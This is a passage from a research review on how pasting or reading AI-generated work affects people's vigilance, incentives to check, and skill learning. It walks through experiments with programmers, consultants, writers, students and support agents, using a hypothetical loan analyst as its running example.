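Nadia's situation is a little different because she learns whether a memo is right by checking it, but she could get stuck in a similar way. Suppose she checks her first fifty memos, finds one error and sensibly decides to paste from then on. If the lender then starts sending her more complicated companies and the error rate rises to 5 percent, she may not notice because she no longer checks, and her customers may not notice for years. In ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023), Gurkan recommends learning from the machine continually and not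 just selectively. Nadia could do this by checking a few memos at random, even when the rule is to paste.

### Laziness or bad incentives?

Nadia could have pasted the memo for several reasons, though a manager who finds an error in it may call her lazy. This table uses the same invented numbers, and a check always costs $5.

| Why Nadia pastes | What a check is worth to the lender | What Nadia thinks it is worth to her |
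|---|---|---|
| Checking isn't worthwhile | $2.40 | $2.40 |
| Bad incentives: she bears a quarter of the loss | $6 | $1.50 |
| Misplaced trust: she thinks the error rate is 2 percent, but it's 5 percent | $6 | $2.40 |
| Laziness | $6 | $6 |

The last row is the only one in which the worker skips a check that she believes would be worth her while. If bad incentives are the main problem, making errors have more serious consequences for the worker should help a lot.

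The best test comes from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 participants about obscure visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In some conditions they earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

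In the third study, the researchers reminded participants of the money before every question.

| | No AI, no money at stake | No AI, money at stake | AI, no money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |

Money made people more careful. They consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they got more answers right. But they still did much worse than people without AI, and they rarely admitted that they didn't know.

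Misplaced trust explains this better than laziness does. Declining takes hardly any effort, and the pattern was similar in another study where the AI's advice appeared automatically. In an earlier study with the same payments, people with AI access rated their confidence at 74 on average, compared with 38 for people without it. Marcoccia and colleagues also report that incentives did not eliminate the effect in Shaw and Nave's experiments, and Beck and colleagues found that performance bonuses had no consistent effect.

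Ten cents is a small stake compared with a job, though, so an employee who could be fired for a mistake might respond much more strongly. The AI in the film experiments was also wrong by design, whereas trusting a good model is often sensible. Beck and colleagues found that people corrected fewer errors when correction took more work. This could reflect laziness, but it also fits the check-or-paste rule, which predicts the same result when checking takes more effort. Overall, these experiments support misplaced trust more than laziness as an explanation, and they offer some support for bad incentives.

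Employers could pay workers directly for checking. Huang and colleagues find that this would lead more workers to check and would reduce the harm from pasting, provided the employer can observe the checking. But paying for checks gets more expensive as models improve. Singh and colleagues describe a result by Bastani and Cachon in which a firm may prefer a less reliable AI because motivating people to stay vigilant with a highly reliable one costs so much. In Nadia's case, each error she caught would save the lender $200, but the lender would spend about $167 on checks per error caught at a 5 percent error rate and about $417 at a 2 percent rate.

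## What people can do afterwards when AI did the work

Nadia may learn less by pasting a memo, and trials that test people without the AI give an idea of how much less. In some of these trials, AI users learned more than people who hadn't used AI. In several others they learned no more, or less, and some AI users gave up sooner once they had to work without it.

### Learning a new programming library

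In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to use Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that lets a program do several things at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, but none had used Trio before.

Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs. One was a timer that kept printing while other functions ran, and the other looked up records and handled missing ones. Half, chosen at random, could chat with a GPT-4o assistant that could see their code and would write the whole solution if they asked. Everyone had written instructions, could search the web, and earned $150 regardless of how well they did. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the researchers told participants that a quiz would follow but encouraged them to work as quickly as possible.

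The quiz had 14 questions about the ideas they had just used, and nobody could use AI. The AI group averaged about 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) With only 26 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

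The AI group gained little in return. They finished in about 23 minutes on average, compared with 25 for the group without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Everyone in the AI group did finish, though, whereas four people without AI ran out of time on the second program.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding out why code fails) and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison, so it's weaker evidence than the overall result. A plausible reason for the pattern is that people without AI got more practice fixing errors. The typical person without AI ran into three errors while working, compared with one for the typical AI user. Some were just mistyped names, but others came from misunderstanding how Trio runs its functions, a topic on the quiz, so fixing them was relevant practice. Debugging also matters more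 than the other skills if programmers are going to supervise AI-written code.

As a group, the AI users rated their own learning lower than the others rated theirs, and some commented that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. They judged their learning more accurately than the people who studied the painters, most of whom misjudged which method had taught them more. It may be easier to notice that you haven't learned something right after a quiz on it.

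Shen and Tamkin struggled to find people who would work without AI. In two early pilots, between a quarter and a third of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, even after stricter warnings. For the main trial, they switched to another recruitment site and watched recordings of participants' screens.

### What the programmers did with the assistant

Shen and Tamkin also used the recordings to sort 24 people in the AI group into six patterns of assistant use, based on what they asked, how often they asked and how much of the time they spent coding.

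| What they did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only for code and pasted it as the answer | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
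| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The four people in the top row worked like Nadia. They finished first and hit few or no errors, but scored far below the average for people without AI. The two people who had the AI write the code and then asked about it worked more like Paul. Until the code ran, they had done almost the same thing as the four who pasted, yet they got the highest scores.

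The people who kept asking the AI to fix or check their code scored lowest. They also took the longest, so rushing alone can't explain their scores. They each sent the assistant between 5 and 15 messages, but they used them to get the problem solved and apparently didn't find out what had caused it. A manager looking at their chat logs might have thought they were working hard to understand Trio.

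If we weight the rows by the number of people in them, the twelve people in the top three averaged about 33 percent and the twelve in the bottom three about 69 percent, slightly above the group without AI. But this compares the better half of the AI group with the whole of the other group, so it doesn't show that AI does no harm to people who use it thoughtfully. Some of the patterns also contain only two or three people. Shen and Tamkin didn't assign anybody to a pattern, so the higher scores may simply reflect that people who learn well ask better questions.

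In the same study, nine people pasted the AI's code into their programs, nine retyped it, four did some of each, and four mostly wrote their own. Those who pasted finished fastest but scored about the same on the quiz as those who retyped. This fits the generation effect, which depends on producing an answer yourself. Retyping an answer takes longer than pasting it but requires no more thought about what it means. So an employer who banned pasting would probably slow people down without teaching them more.

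### Is the trial fair to AI?

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke thinks it is obvious that people learn less about code when AI writes it for them, but he has several objections to how people have used the trial.

He points out that some people retyped the AI's code, which made the time savings look smaller than they can be. He calculates that without those people, the AI users were 25 percent faster. He is probably right that the trial understates the time saved, especially since the 35-minute limit also cut short the four slowest people without AI. His 25 percent figure is less reliable, because removing slow people from only one group undoes the random assignment. None of this affects the quiz result, since the people who pasted the code scored no better than those who retyped it.

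He also finds it odd that Anthropic funded a trial that used GPT-4o, which was already dated. But GPT-4o could write both programs correctly, so a better model could hardly have done more for the people who delegated everything. A better model might have given clearer explanations to those who wanted to understand Trio, which could have raised their scores. Shen and Tamkin didn't test coding agents, but they expect that agents, which leave even less for the user to do, would reduce learning further, and that seems likely.

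Goedecke's point is that companies pay engineers to deliver working software, not to learn. An employer may therefore not mind if engineers learn less from their work, but the engineers still lose just as much learning. Goedecke suggests that engineers may one day spend a fifth of their time studying their own code, much as doctors take courses to keep up.

He argues that people who work faster do more tasks, so they may learn more in total even if they learn less from each. Someone who learns 75 percent as much per task with AI breaks even by doing a third more tasks. In the trial, the AI group scored 50 percent and the group without AI scored 67 percent, which is about the same ratio, but the AI group worked only about 9 percent faster. The four people who delegated everything scored 58 percent as much as the group without AI, so they would have needed to do about 70 percent more tasks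 to break even, but they were only about 28 percent faster.

The AI group probably learned less than 75 percent as much, because anyone can pick up a few points on a quiz by guessing or from general knowledge of Python. But modern agents save far more time than the assistant in the trial did. If an agent turns an hour's work into ten minutes, an engineer who does six times as many tasks learns the same amount overall if she learns a sixth as much from each one. Nobody has measured whether engineers learn that much per task when they use agents. Goedecke himself suspects that there is no substitute for working through the code by hand.

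### Consultants doing a data scientist's job

In Shen and Tamkin's study, the AI assistant made little difference to how fast people worked. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, AI greatly expanded what people could produce, but the researchers found no sign that participants knew more afterwards.

The participants were management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), most of whom had never coded or knew only the basics. In spring 2024, a random half got access to GPT-4 through ChatGPT and 15 to 20 minutes of training in using it for technical problems. The other half got training in using Google and websites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Each consultant then had 90 minutes for each of two tasks, drawn at random from three that BCG would normally give to a data scientist:

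- cleaning and combining two sets of customer data in Python
- finding the faults in a statistical analysis and interpreting its results
- using past football matches to build a model that predicts results

The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would get them wrong on its own. Someone who pasted its first answer would have failed, so these consultants had to do at least part of the thinking.

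Accounts of the trial give the number of participants as 986, 573 or 487, depending on which stage they count. The researchers assigned 986 consultants to the two groups, 573 began, and 487 finished both tasks, 260 with ChatGPT and 227 without. Most of the main results come from the 487. The two groups lost people at similar rates, so dropping out probably didn't create the differences between them. But the consultants who stayed for three hours of unfamiliar technical work were probably keener than the colleagues who never started, so the results may not apply to a firm that makes everybody do it.

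*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, a later version of the paper, reports that the consultants with ChatGPT outscored those without it by 49 percentage points on the coding task, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. It also compares the consultants with 44 BCG data scientists who did the tasks without AI. On coding, consultants without ChatGPT scored 63 points below the data scientists, and those with it scored 14 points below.

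Afterwards, everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, including ones on how to filter rows in Python and how to handle missing data. The two groups did about equally well. Wiles and colleagues found that having used ChatGPT didn't help consultants even on questions related to the tasks they had just done.

*Nature Human Behaviour* has since published the trial, according to Neely (2026), in *The skill was in the tool, not the person*. Neely, who advises companies, writes that the consultants lost the improvement when they lost the tool. That goes further than the evidence, because nobody asked them to clean another set of data without ChatGPT. Five questions are also a crude test of what someone learned from three hours' work, and one of them was about the chance of getting three heads in a row. Someone could have learned a lot about combining customer records without getting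 any better at probability.

The trial also didn't test technical knowledge at the start, so the researchers could compare the groups' knowledge afterwards (*K*₁ in the notation from Fan's paper) but not how much it had changed from *K*₀. Perhaps neither group learned anything, or perhaps both learned the same amount. If both did learn, the consultants with ChatGPT produced much better work and learned as much as colleagues who had struggled through the tasks with search engines. The earlier version of the abstract said that people retained "little to no knowledge", while the later one more carefully says there is no evidence that they were better at answering the questions.

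Using ChatGPT did leave people with a worse idea of what it could do. Before and after the tasks, the researchers asked everyone how likely GPT-4 was to solve each of a set of problems. The groups started out about equally confident. After spending three hours on tasks that ChatGPT got wrong on its own, its users rated its chances 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the others did on all four of the problems it couldn't solve. One of these was choosing the next move in a game of noughts and crosses.

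They may have credited ChatGPT with corrections they had made themselves. Either way, this gives some reason to doubt that people will learn when to check a model just by using it. The harm in this trial seems to have been small, since consultants who were overconfident about ChatGPT beforehand benefited only slightly less than the rest.

### Ten minutes of help with fractions

The programmers and consultants were all doing something unfamiliar. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested skills that most adults already have. Its three online experiments involved 1,222 people in the United States. Two used fractions, and one used reading questions like those on the SAT, an American college admissions test.

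In each experiment, a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar while they worked through 5 to 12 problems. The researchers had already given GPT-5 the problem, and in the fraction experiments the solution as well, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the answer at once. After about ten minutes the sidebar disappeared, and everyone did three more problems alone. People could skip any problem. Their pay didn't depend on how many they got right, and the researchers told them so.

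| Results on the last three problems | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, no AI | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The result in the first row looks the most dramatic but is the least trustworthy. To exclude people who couldn't do fractions at all, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. But people in the AI group could pass this test by asking GPT-5. The rule and a simple attention check together removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 people with it, so the AI group probably kept many more people who were bad at fractions.

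Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and in the second experiment they fixed it with a short test before anyone had AI. The gap was then 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first experiment. That gap is still unlikely to be chance, but the difference in skipping could well be chance. The reading experiment also began with a test, but it had only one question.

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the AI. The 189 who said they had mainly got answers from it went on to solve 65 percent of the last three problems and skip 13 percent. The 82 who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent and skipped 5 percent, about the same as people who had worked without AI. So the loss was concentrated among those who had asked for answers, though the hints don't seem to have taught people much either.

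This comparison is less fair than it looks, because the groups' similar scores on the test at the start can hide differences between them. Another 37 people said they hadn't used the AI at all, and they solved 89 percent of the last problems. People who had no access to AI solved 77 percent. The AI can't explain that difference, since both groups had done the earlier fractions by themselves. The 37 were probably more skilled or more conscientious to begin with, and the three easy problems at the start didn't reveal it. People who asked for hints may have differed from people who asked for answers in the same way.

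### Three reasons why scores could drop

Suppose the lender's model is down for a day and Nadia writes a bad memo. She may never have learned how to judge whether a company can pay its debts. Or she may know how, but see little point in spending a morning on something the model will do in seconds tomorrow. Or she may be able and willing but out of practice at starting from a blank page, and might be fine by her third memo. The right remedy depends on the cause. A bonus might motivate her, and a few days of practice might get her back into the routine, but neither would immediately teach her what she never learned.

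Researchers could distinguish these explanations by testing people again some days later, after they have had time to get used to working alone, and paying them for right answers. Shen and Tamkin, Wiles and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all tested people straight after the tasks. Wiles and colleagues found no drop, although their ChatGPT users may have learned more and then tried less hard on the questions. For the other two trials, we have only indirect evidence.

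The evidence that people did worse because they lacked knowledge is strongest for the programmers. None of them had used Trio before, so they had no Trio skills to lose. The gap between the two groups' quiz scores was also larger on some kinds of question than on others, whereas a general loss of effort would probably have lowered all the scores by similar amounts. Having to adjust to working without the assistant is a less likely explanation, because the quiz was a new kind of task for both groups. Low motivation remains possible, since everyone earned $150 regardless of score.

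The fractions result is harder to interpret. People who used GPT-5 missed out on practice, though ten minutes is too short for them to have forgotten how to multiply. People without AI worked through the earlier problems themselves, and everyone saw the correct solution after a wrong answer. One of the last three problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was identical to one everyone had seen a few minutes earlier, and another used the same sum, 2/3 + 1/4. Someone who had already worked out that sum had a head start over someone who had asked GPT-5 for the answer. This probably explains at least part of the 6-point gap.

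Missed practice is a less convincing explanation for the 13-point gap in the reading experiment, because five questions are unlikely to teach an adult much about reading. Motivation may have mattered more. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of low motivation, because there was no penalty for a wrong answer and a guess could have been right. They suggest that quick answers from AI change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that doing one alone feels like more work than it used to.

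Skipping explains only part of the drop. Among the problems people attempted, the AI group got about 83 percent right in the reading experiment, and the others got about 90 percent. In the second fraction experiment, the figures were about 79 and 83 percent. Low motivation could explain some of the remaining gap, since a bored person can also answer carelessly.

In their second and third experiments, Liu and colleagues tried to address the adjustment problem by giving the people without AI a sidebar too. It contained worked examples or general tips and disappeared when GPT-5 did, so a sudden change on the screen probably didn't cause the drop. But losing a page of tips is a much smaller shock than losing something that answers every question, and people had only three problems in which to recover. We can't tell whether the gap would have closed by the tenth problem.

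An experiment with logic puzzles gives a better test of motivation, because participants were paid for right answers. In Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, 124 people with college degrees used five clues to put six objects in order. They did some puzzles alone, then had 20 minutes in which two of the three groups could get help, then did more puzzles alone. They could earn up to $1.50 extra in the last part. The help came from a simulated AI, which revealed the correct position of one object for each click of a button. A solved puzzle was worth one point, and people lost a tenth of a point per click in one group and almost twice as much in the other.

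All three groups got better at the puzzles. Between the first and last parts, the number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group with no help, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. So people with cheap help improved about two-thirds as much as people with none. We would expect this pattern if help slows skill formation.

The evidence that cheap help did harm is weak. If it did none, a difference this large between cheap help and no help would still turn up by chance almost one time in ten. People clicked about twice as often when help was cheap (6.7 times on average, against 3.3), but that difference isn't much more certain. Of the 82 people who could get help, 33 never asked for it.

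Wu and colleagues also measured the share of time people worked alone before asking for help. Those who worked alone for longer improved more, while the number of times they clicked for help made no difference after adjusting for their initial skill. This resembles the result for the programmers, some of whom asked the assistant many questions and still did well. But people chose how long to keep trying, so those who tried longest may have been the ones who were making progress. A simulated helper that reveals one position at a time is also very different from a chatbot that will write the whole memo.

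In the last part, all three groups were equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took an average of 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had had none. That counts against the idea that they had stopped caring, since people who have given up usually hurry or guess. They may have missed out on learning a quicker method, or they may have needed a few puzzles to get used to working without the button. If they were still getting used to it, they should have sped up over the last part, but Wu and colleagues report only the average for that part.

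## Learning from reading model text

Someone who pastes a model's memo misses the practice of writing it but gets a finished memo about a case they know. If Nadia reads it, she can see how a credit memo is organised, which ratios belong in it and how much to say about each. She also has the furniture chain's accounts, so she can trace each sentence to the figures it's based on. A textbook example would be about another company, and her manager probably doesn't have time to write a sample memo for her.

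A worked example is a problem with its full solution written out. Education researchers have repeatedly found that novices learn more from studying worked examples than from attempting the same problems themselves. According to cognitive load theory, a beginner who doesn't know the method spends most of her attention looking for something to try and has little left for noticing what works, whereas an example saves her the search. The advantage shrinks as people gain experience, and can even reverse, because they can already do the steps the example spells out.

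A model can produce an example like this for every task, several times a day. Even a user who takes in only a little from each one might learn more than she would by writing poor memos that nobody comments on. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) argues that people can still learn from a task they delegate if they review and critique the result, but some evidence suggests that just looking at a good result can be enough.

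### Cover letters

The best evidence comes from *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025; revised February 2026), which reports three experiments with about 7,200 people recruited online. In each, participants spent two minutes improving a badly written cover letter, then took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making a text easy to navigate.

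The first experiment had 2,238 participants. A third practised on another bad letter with an AI tool that rewrote text according to the five principles, a third practised without it, and a third skipped the practice. Then everyone had seven minutes to improve a new letter without AI. The researchers disabled copying and pasting and paid people according to how well they did.

GPT-4o scored the letters from 0 to 10 on each principle. People who had practised with AI averaged 5.0, those who had practised alone 4.5, and those who hadn't practised 4.4. The difference between the two practice groups was 0.38 standard deviations, so the average person who had practised with AI did better than about 65 percent of those who had practised alone. A day later, 87 percent of participants took a similar test, and the difference was 0.41 standard deviations.

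The AI group learned more even though they practised for less time (3.7 minutes on average, compared with 4.2 for people working alone), typed less and reported less effort. But they thought they had learned only about as much as the other groups. When Lira and colleagues described the experiment to 150 other people, nearly two-thirds predicted that practising alone would teach more than practising with AI.

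Of the people with the tool, 95 percent changed its text before submitting it, so this isn't yet evidence about pasting. They may have learned from the editing. A later experiment with 2,003 people tested this by replacing the group that skipped practice with one that only saw a letter the AI had already rewritten. The 679 people in that group couldn't edit the letter, and the researchers didn't tell them that an AI had written it.

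| Compared with practising alone | Same day | One day later |
|---|---|---|
| Practised with the AI tool | +0.34 SD | +0.29 SD |
| Only saw an AI letter | +0.37 SD | +0.32 SD |

People who only saw a letter did as well as people who had the tool, though they spent about three minutes less on the practice stage than those who worked alone. The next-day results are less precise, because the researchers invited only 800 people back and 633 came, but a difference this large would rarely occur by chance.

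Seeing a finished letter didn't seem to discourage people either. In this experiment, people who had seen the AI's letter typed more and spent slightly longer on the test than those who had practised alone. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people who had used AI skipped more problems once they lost it.

This is the closest test so far of passive exposure to a model's text. The example group didn't write, edit or ask questions, so whatever they gained must have come from what they saw. The result also fits what happened to the people who could edit. GPT-4o gave the AI's own letters an average score of 7.8, but gave the letters submitted by people with the tool only 6.2. Some of these people may not have used the tool's version, but their changes don't seem to have improved the letters by this measure or taught them anything extra.

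### How this differs from pasting

Nadia could paste a memo without reading it, but the people in the example group had nothing to do except look at the letter. They had also just struggled with a bad letter of their own and taken a lesson on what makes a good one, so they knew what to look for. After the practice stage they saw the example again, this time with a comment suggesting one improvement. An office worker who pastes an email between meetings has none of this help.

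People also learned fairly superficial things. In the example experiment, about half of the gain in overall score came from formatting, such as putting the most important points in bold, and another quarter came from making the letter easier to navigate. The example group was hardly better at keeping words and sentences short than people who had practised alone. Headings and bold text are easy to notice in one letter and add to the next.

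The scoring probably also made the AI look better than it was. The tool rewrote letters according to the five principles, and GPT-4o then marked people on those same principles. Lira and colleagues checked the scoring. Two human raters agreed with GPT-4o almost as well as they agreed with each other, and Claude's scores also showed a benefit. Lira and colleagues also asked judges which of two letters would make them more likely to offer an interview. The judges chose letters by people who had seen an AI example 52 percent of the time, and letters by people who had practised alone 47 percent of the time. So the improvement was real, but an employer might barely notice it.

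The choice of measure matters most in the remaining experiment, in which 2,997 people revised a letter with the AI tool, with Google, or with a rewrite and comments from a professional editor. The editors averaged 25 years of experience. GPT-4o scored people's later letters 0.20 standard deviations higher if they had used the AI than if they had worked with an editor, but human judges chose letters from the two groups equally often. The tool therefore seems to have taught people about as much as an editor did, though it costs almost nothing to use.

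### Essays on an unfamiliar subject

A cover letter is mostly about form. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) tested whether people also pick up facts and ideas. In the experiment, 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont had up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write a 500-word essay about it. A random half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. Everyone then answered five questions without help. About a week later, in an unannounced second round, they answered ten more and wrote another essay on the same topic, again without help.

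Students without AI got 56 percent of the first questions right, and access to AI added 7.2 percentage points, or 0.28 standard deviations. A week later, the students without AI got 50 percent right, and those who had been allowed to use it scored 3.9 points higher, or 0.21 standard deviations, so about 54 percent of the gain in points remained. The students who had been allowed to use AI also wrote better second essays, by 0.24 standard deviations.

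In the earlier, July 2026 version of the paper, Contractor and Reyes reported a first gain of 0.27 standard deviations, about 76 percent of which persisted. The October version reports almost the same first gain but a smaller second one. With this many students, the true gain after a week could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to about 8 points, so neither version's percentage is very informative.

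Another problem with the first test is that students with AI access broke the rules more often, for instance by looking things up. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for about a fifth of the gain. When they exclude everyone who admitted breaking the rules, the gain falls from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. The result from the second session, a week later, is less precise, but nobody broke the rules in that session.

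Both groups worked for most of the 35 minutes, but the students with AI spent a smaller share of that time writing and a larger share reading and searching for information. They may have learned more just because they read more. Students in a lab have little else to do with the time they save on writing, whereas Nadia would start her next memo or go home. Contractor and Reyes make a similar point and don't conclude that wider use of AI will raise learning overall.

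Other experiments support their result, though. They pooled 14 in which people learned with AI and then took a test without it, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. Many of these tested AI tutors with restrictions, such as giving hints instead of answers, so the average is weak evidence of what people learn when they paste in AI output.

### Students who had ChatGPT write the essay

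Some of the students delegated their essays to ChatGPT. A research assistant read the chat logs and sorted the students who had used it into augmentation users (who worked with the AI), automation users (who had it do the work for them), and mixed users (who did both). Another 3 percent had only off-topic conversations. The table shows how many standard deviations each type scored above or below students without AI access.

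| | Augmentation | Mixed | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ChatGPT users | 61% | 27% | 9% |
| Essay text a detector flagged as AI-written | 21% | 57% | 86% |
| First essay, with AI | +0.09 | +0.89 | +1.50 |
| Second essay, without AI | +0.23 | +0.25 | −0.14 |
| First test | +0.34 | +0.58 | +0.29 |
| Second test | +0.24 | +0.28 | −0.24 |

The automation users handed in by far the best essays, but a week later their advantage had vanished. They made up 9 percent of the ChatGPT users, only about six students. Even so, the fall in their essay scores is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. Their test scores are much less certain, and the true effect a week later could easily have been positive. The students also chose how to use ChatGPT, so the automation users may have differed from the others from the start.

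The mixed users are better evidence on whether someone can learn from text she didn't write. A detector flagged more than half of their essay text as AI-written. Yet they had the highest scores on the first test, and a week later they still did at least as well as the augmentation users. They also asked ChatGPT to explain things and spent about as much time reading and searching as the augmentation users, while automation users spent about a third less. It seems that having the AI write much of the essay did little harm to students who still read about the subject.

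### Answering questions about the same problem

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, studied a task more like Nadia's. They recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina and gave each an email from an imaginary boss about a struggling business, such as a cafeteria. Participants had to reply with a diagnosis and a solution, based on a short report with a chart and a table. A randomly chosen half were given an assistant based on GPT-4.1, which already had the report.

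The assistant raised the quality of the replies by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education (less than half of a degree or other course after high school) and by 0.83 among the rest. Right after submitting their replies, everyone lost access to the assistant and answered three questions about the same business. They had to recall a fact, interpret the chart, and summarise the root cause for the boss, who hadn't yet read the email.

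Among people with less education, those who had used the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. Among people with more education, the difference was also positive but could easily be due to chance. These estimates may be slightly low, because about 13 percent of the people who weren't supposed to use AI seem to have used it.

Cruces and colleagues don't call this learning. They describe the questions as a way to find out whether the gains came purely from delegation, and say they aren't a general test of skill formation. Participants got the questions immediately after working on the problem they covered, so someone could answer by remembering what the assistant had said. Suppose Nadia's manager asks her what the furniture chain's main weakness is. If she answers correctly, he knows that she read the memo. To find out whether she could spot a weakness herself,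 he would have to give her another company's accounts.

The questions are still useful for judging whether people had read what they submitted. Someone who had pasted the assistant's reply unread would have struggled to name the root cause, which people without the assistant had to look for. If most of the AI users had pasted replies unread, they would probably have scored lower than the group without the assistant, but they didn't.

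Some of them probably pasted without much thought. Cruces and colleagues divided the people with access by how heavily they relied on the assistant and how engaged they were with the task. Heavy users wrote good replies even when they put in little time and effort, so a boss who saw only the emails could not have told them apart from heavy users who worked hard. But people did substantially better on the later questions only if they had combined heavy use with sustained effort.

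### What support agents did when the tool failed

All these experiments gave people AI for one short task, whereas people who paste AI output at work do it for months. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 customer-support agents, most in the Philippines, who answered questions about a company's business software by text chat. An AI tool suggested replies in real time, which the agents could send unedited, edit or ignore. With the tool, they resolved 15 percent more problems per hour.

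The tool occasionally broke down for a few minutes or hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed it with a load test, and almost no chats received suggestions. These outages let the researchers see how agents worked without the suggestions they were used to. If the agents had come to depend on the tool, their chats should have taken longer during outages than before they got it.

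During outages, agents' chats were about 15 to 25 percent shorter than before they had the AI tool. This improvement built up gradually, with chats hardly any shorter in outages one month after an agent started using the tool but clearly shorter after three months. When the tool was working, by contrast, chats became 10 to 15 percent shorter almost at once and then stayed about the same. This is what we would expect if the tool helped immediately but agents needed time to learn from it.

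The agents who had copied the most seem to have learned the most. On average, agents followed 38 percent of the suggestions, either pasting the suggested text or typing something very similar. During outages, those who had followed many suggestions in their first month became much faster, while those who had followed few showed no improvement, even after a long time with the tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that agents had to try a suggestion to find out how customers would react. An agent who would never have thought to recap the problem halfway through a chat might paste a message that does so, see that the customer likes it, and do the same next time.

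Before the AI tool was introduced, managers reviewed only a few of each agent's chats in brief weekly sessions, and often told agents they were too slow without explaining how to be faster. The tool was trained on past conversations, including those of the company's best agents, and gave specific suggestions in most chats. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most. The most skilled agents became no more productive, and the quality of their work fell slightly. This fits the research on worked examples, which help people less once they know the method.

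The outage results have several weaknesses:

- Outages were rare and didn't necessarily happen at random. The agents seem to have saved more time during outages than when the tool was working, which would be odd if the chats were otherwise alike. They may have had easier chats during the outages.
- An outage didn't always affect everyone, so some of these chats may still have had suggestions.
- The researchers could measure only how long each chat took, and not whether the agent solved the problem. An agent who rushes looks the same as one who has improved.
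- The agents decided for themselves how many suggestions to follow, and those who followed many may have been keener to learn.

General job experience is a less convincing explanation for the improvement, because the agents who ignored most suggestions were also gaining experience and didn't get faster during outages. The outages are good evidence that months of copying didn't make these agents slower when working without suggestions, and weaker evidence that it made them better.

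### When a finished text can teach

The table compares these results with Shen and Tamkin's trial, in which programmers who had used AI did worse on a quiz.

| | Did people read the model's text? | Later task | Time until the last test | Result for people with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lira and colleagues, example only | Probably | Improving another cover letter | One day | +0.32 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes | Some more than others | New questions on the same topic | One week | +0.21 SD |
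| Cruces and colleagues | Some more than others | Questions about the same problem | None | +0.17 SD, less educated people only |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Yes, if they chose what to send | Chats with new customers | Minutes or hours | Chats 15–25% shorter |
| Shen and Tamkin | Some more than others | Questions on the ideas behind the code | None | −0.74 SD |

None of these studies has a group known to have pasted the text without reading it. The closest are Contractor and Reyes's six automation users and the heavy users in Argentina who made little effort. There is no good evidence that either group kept any benefit, so the case that passive users learn applies only to people who at least look at what they send.

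Reading isn't always enough, because some kinds of text show less of what made them good. A reader can see that a cover letter has short paragraphs and clear headings. The programs in Shen and Tamkin's trial worked, but they didn't show why one line had to wait for another, which is the sort of thing the quiz tested. Lira and colleagues doubt that their result would carry over to mathematics or programming, where the final answer often doesn't show how someone reached it. Nadia could learn from a model's credit memo how to arrange one and which ratios to report, but she might not learn why the model used one measure of debt and not another.

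What people would have learned without AI also matters, and may explain much of the disagreement between the trials. In Lira and colleagues' first experiment, people who practised alone did hardly better than those who didn't practise at all, and a day later there was still no clear difference, so the AI users missed out on almost no learning by not practising alone. Shen and Tamkin's AI users missed out on much more, because programmers working without AI have to work out what the error messages mean when their programs fail. People in Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiment could likewise check an arrangement against the clues, but someone writing a cover letter alone gets no such feedback. Nadia probably misses out on a lot of learning by pasting if her manager returns her drafts covered in corrections, but she may learn more from the model's memos than from her own if he files them unread.

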